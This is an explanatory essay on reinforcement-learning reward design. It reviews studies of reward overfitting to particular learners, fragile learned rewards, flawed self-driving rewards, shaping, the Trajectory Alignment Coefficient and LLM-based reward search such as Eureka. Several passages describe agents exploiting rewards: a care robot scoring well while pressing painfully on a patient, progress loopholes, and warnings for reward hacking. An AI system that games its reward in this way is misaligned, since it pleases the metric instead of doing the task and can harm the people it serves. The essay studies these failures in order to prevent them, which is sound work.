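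This defence depends on estimating the scores accurately, because the guarantee that R⋆ does at least as well as the designer's measure applies only to true averages. If the designer picks the best of thousands of rewards after ten runs each, that reward may do worse than the designer's measure.

The best reward function also depends on the learner, as Sorg's main example shows. In Fish-or-Bait, an agent on a 6×6 grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to another corner and use it to eat a fish, worth 1. Sorg searched for the best reward for Q-learning agents with lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The best rewards produced agents that ate worms for lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, but agents that fished from 26,000 steps on, because they then had enough time to learn to fish and benefit from it.

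The worm-eating agents earned about 0.04 per step. Agents with the fishing reward needed about 12,000 steps to learn, so to break even at around 25,500 steps, they must earn about 0.076 per step afterwards. If the designer kept the reward tuned for 25,000 steps but let the agent run for 50,000, the agent would collect about 2,000 from worms, compared with about 2,900 under the fishing reward.

A stronger learner can cause the same problem without a longer lifetime, as with the boat that drives the course only until its learner improves. The search for R⋆ does not involve testing the best policy under R⋆.

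The choice of reward function also affects comparisons between learners. In the learning-rate table, a rate of 0.05 beats 0.25 by about 44,300 points if both train on [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], but by about 10,700 if both train on [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05]. If each rate gets the reward that suits it better, the difference is about 21,400. Booth and colleagues point out the same problem in studies that remove part of an algorithm and find worse performance. The part may be useful, or performance may have dropped because the researchers tuned the reward with that part in place.

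### Learned rewards that fail with a new agent

Rewards learned from human preferences can be specific to a single training run. In a common method, an agent and a reward network learn together. People compare short clips of the agent's behaviour, the reward network learns to fit their choices, the agent trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have usually judged the learned reward by how well that same agent behaves.

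In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze the final learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and generated the preferences from its known true reward. Each reward network learned from 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. They varied the original agent's total training time from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

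Longer training improved the original agent's true return but lowered the true return of the new agents. A designer watching only the original agent would have concluded that the reward was improving.

The likely explanation, which McKinney and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that longer training leaves fewer clips of bad running. With 1 million steps, the agent trains for 20,000 steps between rounds, and the clips show bad, middling and good running. With 8 million, it trains for 160,000 steps between rounds, and nearly all the clips show good running, so the final reward network has been trained on little of the clumsy movement a new agent starts with. In a simple 10×10 grid, longer training did not noticeably hurt new policies, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one did increase.

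The reward had come to depend on the history of one run. This isn't quite reward overfitting as Booth and colleagues define it, because the new agents used the same algorithm (SAC) and hyperparameters, so the learning context hardly changed. The problem is more basic, since there is little point in trying a reward with a different learner if it can't train a second copy of the same one.

The low true returns on HalfCheetah could also be due to flaws in the frozen rewards or to the new agents' failure to learn from them. Scoring the original and new agents under the frozen reward would help distinguish these explanations.

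Another of their experiments does separate reward flaws from learning failures. The agent was supposed to stay in the inner of two rooms on a 20×20 grid. McKinney and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each learned reward instead of training new agents, so poor exploration could not be the cause of any failure. Some of these policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The original agents had rarely entered the outer room, so the reward network had little data about it and sometimes gave parts of it high rewards by accident. Averaging five separately trained reward networks made these peaks smaller, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original agent. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. McKinney and colleagues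 caution that averaging may not be the right remedy in larger tasks.

A learned reward that passes the retraining test may still fail in another environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes small grids in which the learned rewards differed substantially from the true ones, yet policies trained on either had almost identical returns. If a new version of the grid had contained an object that destroyed the goal, the same learned reward would have sent an agent towards it.

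## What practitioners do when they adjust rewards by trial and error

A reward can work with one learner and fail with another, and how designers work affects whether they end up with such a reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two universities, who had all designed a reward within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error.

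Survey respondents also reported how they had judged their rewards during this process, and could give several answers. Eighteen watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only six plotted the return under the reward they were changing, and two used that reward to score example recordings. Most of them therefore looked at the agent's behaviour without plotting this return, which would help explain the behaviour.

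Watching an agent can also mislead. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people rated from video whether robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for a robot arm doing jobs such as pressing a button, but at 0.36 for robots that care for patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Video doesn't show how hard a robot presses. One care robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

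### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely. Eight of the research groups explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and adjusted the terms or weights until the agent drove well enough.

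For nine papers, Knox and colleagues could estimate the return of two trips, one in which the car drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. The calculation leaves out discounting, which would usually favor the crash even more because the penalty comes after the reward for progress.

Knox and colleagues count this wrong ranking as a flaw in the reward, though it doesn't by itself show how severe the flaw is. The best policy may still be a good one, since a safe drive to the destination may earn more than either trip. The ranking matters most when the learner can't yet drive safely. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes away 20 for a collision. Driving then beats parking for any car that covers more than 20 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even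 distance for the published rewards. None required the car to crash less often than a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and even the strictest would approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

Trial and error may have helped produce such lenient penalties. If a half-trained car crashes every 5 kilometres, a penalty of 1,000 makes staying parked the better choice, and the car may never learn to drive. A designer can lower the penalty until the car moves. Knox and colleagues discuss the risk of a car that never moves, but they don't report that any of the eight groups lowered a penalty for this reason. If a group did, it chose a penalty that suited a weak learner and would be far too small for a better one.

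Trial and error probably removed some worse faults. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes, such as a car circling to collect points for progress, and they suggest the designers would have noticed and closed them. But designers can only notice loopholes that their agents find. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train longer on the final reward than on the earlier candidates, which gives the agent time to find more loopholes.

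Eight of the ten papers used shaping, and only three of those eight reported returns. Knox and colleagues point out that when a paper doesn't report returns, readers can't tell how far the reward or the learner was responsible for the remaining collisions.

### Thirty people, one task, one hour

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for Hungry Thirsty, the grid where an agent must drink before it can eat. Each participant chose the four reward numbers, one of several algorithms, and its hyperparameters. Their notebook plotted the task metric and the return for each episode and mapped where the agent spent its time. Participants thought aloud, had to train at least three agents, and submitted their best combination after 55 minutes. They earned $40, plus $10 if an agent trained with their combination scored among the top ten.

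The participants were less experienced than the paper's term "experts" suggests. They were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify.

Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two tried just one. About half of the participants pointed out a specific error before at least one of their changes. Others were closer to guessing, like the one who gave a state "some arbitrary small value".

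Almost all of the practitioners (97%) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric. Shaping may still have made sense, because the bonus depended on performance accumulated during training, and a shaped reward might have sped up learning. But the plain metric would have been hard to beat with PPO or A2C, since it was the best of 107 handwritten rewards for both.

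The session was too short for careful diagnosis. Even with DDQN, which took about 3 minutes for a full run on the researchers' own computer, a participant could finish fewer than 20 runs in 55 minutes, too few to train two rewards ten times each. The study is therefore better evidence of how people work under time pressure than of how well they can diagnose problems.

### Testing the submitted rewards without a learner

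To find out which rewards asked for the right behaviour, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, which computes the best policy directly:

1. They computed the best policy under the plain task metric, with a discount factor of 0.99.
2. They computed the best policy under the participant's reward and chosen discount factor.
3. They ran each policy for 100 episodes with the same fixed seed and counted the steps without hunger.
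4. They called the reward valid for that layout if the two counts were the same.

The food and water could be in adjacent corners, which is easier, or opposite corners. The first 12 participants struggled with the original 6×6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4×4 grid.

| Grid | Participants | Valid for adjacent corners | Valid for opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
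| 4×4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout. Bad luck in training can't explain this, because the test involves no training. With only 30 participants, the share whose rewards failed in no layout (47%) could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64% among similar people. The test also doesn't measure how bad a reward is, so one that makes the agent miss a single meal counts the same as one that makes it starve. And because participants chose their own discount factors, some of the invalid results may come from those choices rather than from the four reward values.

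### Why P25's agent stays at the water

Participant P25 wrote the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], whose values apply, in order, to an agent that is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. P25 reasoned that it is best to be neither and worst to be both, and that being only hungry is better than being only thirsty. This ranking is sensible, because an agent that isn't thirsty can eat. But according to Booth and colleagues, the best policy under this reward is to drink forever.

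In the 4×4 grid, opposite corners are nine steps apart. The table shows a lucky trip, in which the agent reaches the food before its thirst returns. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so the agent then eats for ten steps on average and is thirsty again after the last one.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | 10 | 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
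| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |

An agent that spends those 29 steps drinking earns between 4.9 and 8.7, depending on whether thirst can return while it drinks. The agent avoids getting thirsty on the way in only 39% of trips (0.9⁹). On the rest it has to turn back, so fetching food averages about −0.08 per step overall, compared with at least 0.17 for staying at the water.

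Changing the 0.3 to 0 would not repair the reward. Staying at the water would then earn about 0, but even the lucky trip would earn −0.35, because the agent would lose more on the walk back than it gained from the meal. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem in a different reward and realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large. Under P25's original reward, if food is only three steps away and there is little discounting, fetching it averages slightly more than 0.3 per step, which is at least as good as staying. Someone who happened to test the reward in that layout might see nothing wrong.

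Booth and colleagues sorted what participants said into themes and found that 83% rated states by how good they were, as P25 did, while 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. They consider this neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards. P25's reward fits that explanation well, but comparing how often the two groups wrote valid rewards would be a stronger test. Even P23, who explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, wrote [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which does that when the corners are opposite.

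### Scoring the final choice against the rejected rewards

To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues then trained agents on every reward that each participant had tried, running each reward ten times with each of three standard learners (DDQN, PPO and A2C) with fixed settings. A participant counted as having overfit if any rejected reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 points with at least one of these learners, which is four more steps without hunger per episode over 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit by this measure.

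One of them, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, or about 28 steps without hunger per episode. P20 instead submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031, or about one such step every five episodes. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which isn't very different from the reward P20 rejected. The low score is therefore probably due to the size of the numbers, which can stop a neural network from learning without changing the best policy. Training DDQN on the divided reward would test this.

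The 68% is weaker evidence than the validity results. Booth and colleagues' definition requires an overfit reward to do better than the alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it. They never checked this, because they discarded the participants' algorithms and hyperparameters. A participant who simply chose a poor reward would get the same label as one who had fitted a reward closely to a learner.

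The rule also makes the label hard to avoid. If the three learners ranked four rewards independently and every gap exceeded the threshold, someone who picked a reward at random would avoid the label only once in 64 times. Chance differences between runs add to the problem. When Booth and colleagues retrained DDQN on the reward with the most extreme result in their computational experiments, its average fell by over 90,000 points. Some drop was likely after an extreme result, but one that large suggests that the 20,000-point threshold is low.

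They also report a stricter measure, which averages each reward's score over the three learners before comparing rewards. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. Neither measure involves the participants' own learners, but both show that people often rejected a reward that would have worked better with other learners.

### How the two mistakes can combine

An invalid reward and a mistaken choice between rewards can make each other harder to notice. The study didn't measure how often this happened, so what follows is an inference from how the task works.

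Suppose a participant trains an agent on P25's reward with the food and water in opposite corners. The agent stays at the water and the task metric is close to zero. The participant suspects the learning rate and changes it, then tries another algorithm, but every learner that optimizes this reward well will stay at the water. A worse learner might wander off and occasionally eat, so choosing hyperparameters by the task metric would favour it. Comparing returns could reveal the problem, because drinking for a whole 200-step episode earns between 34 and 60, while fetching food would earn about −17. But the return plot only shows what the agent did, so the participant has to work out the return for fetching food.

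The opposite mistake is to edit a valid reward after an unlucky run. The notebook placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so a participant who changed the reward and trained again had usually changed the layout too. A third of the possible placements are in opposite corners. Suppose a valid reward leads to success in 90% of runs with adjacent corners and 30% with opposite ones, or 70% overall. Three in ten participants would then see their first run fail. If they switched to an equally good reward, seven in ten of them would see the next run succeed and could easily credit the edit.

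Booth and colleagues observed that participants who had written a valid reward usually kept editing it. Their survey suggests that similar choices come up in ordinary work. Thirteen of the 24 practitioners said they had changed the reward when their agent stopped improving before it performed well enough, and 11 said they had changed the algorithm or a hyperparameter, with some doing both. A plateau alone doesn't show which change is right, and only six of the 24 had plotted the return.

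### Other studies of reward designers

There is little independent evidence on how people design rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) says that experts still commonly work by trial and error, but it cites Booth and colleagues and Knox and colleagues for this.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Participants were 41% more likely to choose a reward that trained a good policy when they also saw a score of how well each reward matched a person's preferences. Because the success rate with the score can't exceed 100%, participants must have chosen badly at least 29% of the time when they saw only the rewards. This agrees with the earlier finding that people have trouble judging a reward by reading it, but the new study isn't fully independent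 because it uses the same task and Booth and Knox are among its authors.

In an earlier study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants tuned four weights that controlled how a robot arm moved around a person, a vase and a table, and could simulate the resulting motion after each change. They worked faster and got better results when they designed a separate reward for each environment than when they designed one reward for all of them. So even with quick feedback, people found it hard to write one reward that suited several layouts, and many of Booth and colleagues' participants also failed to do this.

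Language models that run the same loop automatically have had mixed results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 ideas for improving the loop, taken from published methods and the researchers themselves, and only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the models mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms, much as the driving researchers had done by hand.

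The same researchers also succeeded with trial and error. They tried 24 versions of the loop on four robot tasks and kept the last, which performed much better than the method they had started from. It also beat that method on the tasks they hadn't used during development. Tuning by trial and error can therefore produce something that works beyond the tasks it was tuned on. But they had tuned a procedure that writes a new reward for each task, and they tested it on new tasks, not with new learners.

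## Revising a reward without fitting it to one learner

Before editing a reward, the designer should write down whether the edit is meant to remove a flaw by changing the best policy, or to help a stuck learner while keeping the best policy the same. The designer can then check whether the edit did what was intended.

### Keeping the hints apart from the task

Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommend writing two reward functions, one that measures outcomes and one that holds any shaping. The agent trains on their sum, and the designer plots both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the outcome-only return falls, the shaping has begun to conflict with the task. Knox closely examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards. None described such a separation, and only two acknowledged that they used shaping.

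The outcome reward should add up to the thing the designer cares about. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal on a grid as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step works, because the return is then minus the time taken. If the reward is instead 1 for every step towards the goal, then without discounting the agent does best by stepping away and back forever. Penalizing only the steps that don't lead towards the goal removes this loophole, but the reward will be wrong if someone moves the goal or if the designer misjudged which steps lead there.

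The task metric has to stay fixed while the reward changes. If the designer edits both, a better score may only mean that the test got easier.

### Potential-based shaping

When the best policy is already right, the designer can speed up learning with potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ(s) is called the potential of state s. Over three steps, the discounted additions are

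(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, provided the policies share a distribution of starting states.

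Shaping needs more care in tasks that end. In the grid with a pit worth 5, walking eight steps to the goal has a return of 6.38 and walking four steps to the pit has a return of 4.00. Suppose a designer gives every state, including the goal and the pits, a potential of 20. With a discount factor of 0.95, each step then gets an extra 0.95 × 20 − 20 = −1. The walk to the pit is shorter, so its return falls only to 0.29 while the return for the goal falls to −0.35, which makes the pit the better destination.

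Setting the potential of every state that ends the task to zero fixes this. Both returns then fall by 20, to −13.62 and −16.00, and reaching the goal still has the higher return. The same example shows why subtracting a constant from every reward can do harm. Knox notes that this leaves the best policies unchanged if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but in most tasks with a goal they don't.

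The proof doesn't cover learning speed. If Φ(s) is the best return available from s, every best action gets a shaped reward of zero on this grid and every other action gets less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. If the potential is high around the pit, shaping draws the agent there, and it may take longer to learn than it would without shaping. Knox also warns that people often overlook the proof's assumptions, including that the agent stores a separate value for every state, which a neural network doesn't do.

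Most reward shaping in practice is not potential-based. Giving a bonus only the first time the agent picks up a key prevents it from collecting the bonus repeatedly, but the bonus may still change which policy is best. Another option is to gradually reduce the extra reward to zero during training, so that the agent finishes on the original reward.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

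A designer can test a revised reward on recorded behaviour before training anything. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how far a reward function and a person agree about which trajectories are better. A trajectory is a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. The coefficient is Kendall's rank correlation with an allowance for ties:

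σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash, has an average return of 4. Most people would rather stay parked than take that gamble, but the reward ranks the gamble higher. The reward's ranking matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, σ would be 1.

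This coefficient helped 11 practitioners choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. Their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. The study took its "expert" ranking from the task metric, so the ranking was more consistent than a real person's would be, and the participants didn't have to produce it.

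In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Another 11 practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of several pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All of them could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

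Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The 20% average doesn't describe a typical participant, because its standard error of 0.20 with five participants is only possible if one of them got close to 100% and the other four got close to zero. The coefficient reduced reported workload by about 30%, but participants who saw it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

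The coefficient doesn't involve a learner, so tuning a reward to raise the coefficient can't fit the reward to PPO or to a lucky seed. The tuning can still fit the reward to the recorded clips. If no clip shows a lander hovering forever, a reward that favours hovering can score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting varied behaviour, for example from partly trained agents with different rewards. On Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

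A low coefficient doesn't prove a reward flaw either. Suppose a person ranks 12 trajectories, of which the top two succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The reward orders 20 of the 66 pairs correctly and ties the other 46, so σ = 20/√(66 × 20) = 0.55. This is lower than the score of the driving reward that favors the gamble, even though the best policy under the sparse reward always succeeds if the task allows. The score is low because the reward doesn't distinguish between failures, which also makes the reward hard to learn from.

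The researchers also trained reward functions to maximize a smooth version of the coefficient. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with these rewards landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% for the simulator's built-in reward. Fitting a reward to one person's choices therefore still missed something that the built-in reward captured.

### Why the winning score is too high

Once several candidate rewards have passed the checks on recorded behaviour, the designer trains agents on them and picks the best. This introduces selection noise. Suppose eight rewards are equally good, and the designer trains one agent on each. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of the eight will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above their shared mean. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the winner scores about 78, but new runs with the same reward will average 50, because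 the high score came from a lucky seed and not from a better reward.

Trying more candidates inflates the best score further. The best of 40 equally good rewards would score about 93. Averaging five runs per reward reduces the excess for eight candidates from 28 points to about 13. Retraining on the winning reward with new seeds removes the excess, as long as the designer reports only the new scores.

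In practice, candidate rewards are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to estimate how much in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. For each of four tasks, they trained PPO on five rewards written by a language model, using the same five seeds for every reward, for a total of 25 runs per task. They then estimated what share of the variation came from the reward.

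| Task | Share of variation due to the reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (find a key, open a door, reach a goal) | 96% | 66–100% |
| KeyCorridor (find a key in a corridor of rooms) | 50% | 0–90% |
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 19% | 0–70% |
| Hopper (hop forwards on one leg) | 7% | 0–63% |

If each candidate gets one run with its own seed, this share is also roughly the fraction of the winner's lead that will remain after retraining. On DoorKey, picking the best of several single runs would rarely mislead a designer. On Hopper, 93% of the lead would disappear, and a designer would need about 50 runs per reward to keep 80% of it. The intervals are too wide to rely on the exact figures, but the difference between DoorKey and Hopper is large.

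### Learners and seeds held back from tuning

Testing a revised reward on new random seeds corrects for luck, but it doesn't show whether the reward is overfitted to the learner used to tune it. To detect that, the designer needs to test the reward with a learner that wasn't used in the tuning.

1. Choose the task metric, the learners, the seeds and the rule for picking a winner before training. Set aside at least one learner and all of the final seeds.
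2. Change one term or weight at a time, and keep the original reward as a candidate. The environment, observations and training length should stay the same.
3. Score recorded trajectories under each candidate, including good ones and known failures. Drop any candidate that ranks an important pair wrongly.
4. Train the remaining candidates with the tuning learners. Record the return as well as the task metric, so that a poor result can be traced to the reward or to the learner.
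5. Train the finalists with every learner, including the one held back, on the new seeds.
6. Report every candidate, with the number of runs, the score for each learner and any runs that crashed.

With four rewards, three learners and five seeds, testing every combination takes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 training runs. If each run lasts 3,000 episodes, that is 180,000 episodes. The designer could reduce this by training in stages. The first stage would train all four rewards with two learners and three seeds, which takes 24 short runs of 500 episodes each, or 12,000 episodes. The second would train only the original reward and the best new one, using full-length runs with three learners and five new seeds. Those 30 runs take 90,000 episodes, so the total is 102,000, or 43% less.

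Short runs save training time, but they favour rewards that produce fast early progress. In FARL's joint search over rewards and learners, the design that led early collapsed later, and one that started slowly performed best in the end. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the short runs that guided their reward revisions. On KeyCorridor, final success averaged 49% with runs of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. They used only three seeds per length, but it would still be sensible to extend a few short runs and check whether the candidates keep the same ranking.

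Fifteen full runs per reward are enough to reliably detect an average difference of about one standard deviation between two rewards. The designer should also look at each learner separately. If the new reward wins with both tuning learners but fails with the third, the next step is to compare how much of the new reward each learner's policy earns. If the third learner's policy earns clearly less than the others, that learner has failed to optimize the reward, and the best policy under that reward may still be good. If the designer then edits the reward to help the third learner, that learner becomes a tuning learner, and the next test needs a learner that hasn't been used for tuning.

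Small tasks allow far more thorough testing. In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues judged each reward by training 540 agents, using three related algorithms, each with 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds per combination. On a large robot task, training even one extra learner may be impractical. A designer who will only use one learner can skip the others but still needs to test with the new seeds.

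Changing one thing at a time is also difficult in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an attempt to do this while improving the paper's own search method. The last step added a new way of choosing checkpoints, but it also switched off early stopping and increased the number of policies trained per search to 40. The method's lead over its starting point rose from 0.01 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any of the three changes could be responsible. Readers can see this because the paper lists all 24 versions tried, with the score of each.

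### Eureka's loop

Language models can now propose and revise rewards much faster than people can. The best-known system that does this is Eureka, which wrote the eight button-pressing rewards. Its language model writes a batch of rewards from a description of the task and the source code of the environment. Eureka trains a policy on each reward and keeps the reward whose policy has the highest task score. It then summarizes how each term of that reward changed during training and gives the summary to the language model, which writes the next batch.

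In the *Bird's-Eye View* experiments, each search ran for five rounds of eight rewards, so it trained 40 policies. Each candidate reward got only one run, and selection noise is largest in that case.

The researchers also tested how much the feedback between rounds contributes by giving Eureka 16 candidates per search on ten robot-arm tasks and dividing them into rounds in different ways. On seven tasks, writing all 16 at once and revising them over several rounds gave similar results. On three of the harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results, so feedback seemed to help. These scores use each policy's best checkpoint and then the best of the 16 candidates, so luck inflates them all somewhat.

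### What the Bird's-Eye View benchmark found

The benchmark compares search methods fairly by giving them the same learner on each suite of tasks. For the robot-arm tasks and some simple simulated bodies, that learner is PPO with its library's default settings. The researchers say they chose a modest learner because a stronger one "solves several MT10 tasks under almost any reasonable reward" (MT10 is the set of ten robot-arm tasks). This suits a benchmark of rewards, but it also means that some differences between rewards exist only for weak learners, so a designer with a better algorithm might not need the search at all.

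Of the 30 design choices, which the researchers tested on nine tasks with five seeds each, these four clearly helped:

- keeping the checkpoint that earned the most of the candidate reward during training, instead of the last one
- summarizing the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search.

With 30 tests at the 95% level, chance alone would produce about 0.75 apparent improvements, so one of the four may not be real. The improvement from choosing checkpoints is the most interesting for diagnosis because it came from selecting a better policy, without improving the rewards. If an earlier checkpoint earned clearly more of the same reward than the final policy, the final policy had a learning failure by definition.

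The rewards also didn't become more like the ones human designers had written for these tasks. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reward. On the robot-arm tasks, it started at about 0.2 for three of the four methods, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and rose slightly over five rounds. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten, while the trained policies improved over the same rounds.

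One explanation is reward overfitting, where the search finds rewards that suit PPO at a million steps. Another is that many different rewards work well and the benchmark's own reward is just one of them. This is plausible because some of the benchmark's rewards can be earned by absurd behaviour. Policies can also improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. RDA, one of the methods, starts each new policy from the best one so far, so a policy in the fifth round may have had five million steps of training instead of one. Eureka starts every policy from scratch, so extra training can't explain its improvement. Training a different learner on the first and last winners of each Eureka search would test for overfitting, but the researchers didn't do this.

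Methods without access to the task score need another way to evaluate policies, and RDA uses a model that evaluates images of the robot. For the best policies, the model's average error against the benchmark's score was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost double its error for the others. It is therefore less reliable for choosing between candidates late in a search, when they are all fairly good.

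### Automatic warnings about a reward

Eureka's summary leaves the language model to work out what went wrong. Wang and colleagues added explicit diagnostic rules. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks. They trained an agent with PPO for 500 episodes on each reward, used the rules to check for problems, and had the language model revise the reward up to three times. They then used PPO to train an agent from scratch for 3,000 episodes on the final version.

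| Warning | When it appears | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5 and success below 20% | An agent that has learned the early steps but not the last one |
| Shaping too weak | Average reward below 0.1 and success below 10% | A run too short for the agent to find the bonuses |
| Plateau | Success rises by less than 5%, after more than 1,000 episodes | A learner that is stuck under a good reward |

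The first rule can catch real flaws, but it can also flag a sound reward. One reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Now suppose a sound reward gives 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.4 for opening the door. An agent that has learned to do both but hasn't yet found the goal earns 0.6 with no successes, which triggers the same warning.

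Rewards written in one attempt led to 58.3% success on DoorKey-8×8 and 31.2% on KeyCorridor, and the full system raised these to 97.6% and 86.7%. However, the full system's prompts also included general advice about common mistakes, which the single-attempt prompt lacked. When the researchers gave both versions the same advice and tested them with three language models on the two tasks, none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. A rival method with the same budget, which tried two rewards, revised them twice without any warnings and kept the best, had higher average success on both tasks, but that difference wasn't significant either.

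Removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which the researchers take as a sign that the rule was raising false alarms. But this test used only three seeds. Removing the plateau rule lowered success from 71% to 18%, although that rule needs more than 1,000 episodes and could never have fired in a run of 500. Since removing it can't have caused the 53-point drop, the 29-point gain from removing the reward-hacking rule may also be chance.

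The false alarms in walking and hopping tasks are much clearer. These tasks have no moment of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero while the average reward was around 2,000. This triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. The researchers replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns are falling or flat, which stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve the results.

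On Hopper, the main problem seems to have been too little training. Agents trained on the simulator's own reward averaged 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. The search with the faulty rule used the same 1,600 episodes in total, but the language model kept editing the reward when the learner needed more training, and the score reached only 525.

### Whether automation removes the confusion

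Automated reward-design systems mostly repeat, at greater speed, the human designer's mistake of blaming the reward for a learning failure. Eureka's language model receives feedback that a reward led to a poor policy, but it can change only the reward. If PPO had an unlucky seed or too little training, the search discards a sound reward. FARL is a partial exception because it can also change the learner and keeps a failed reward available to try with another learner.

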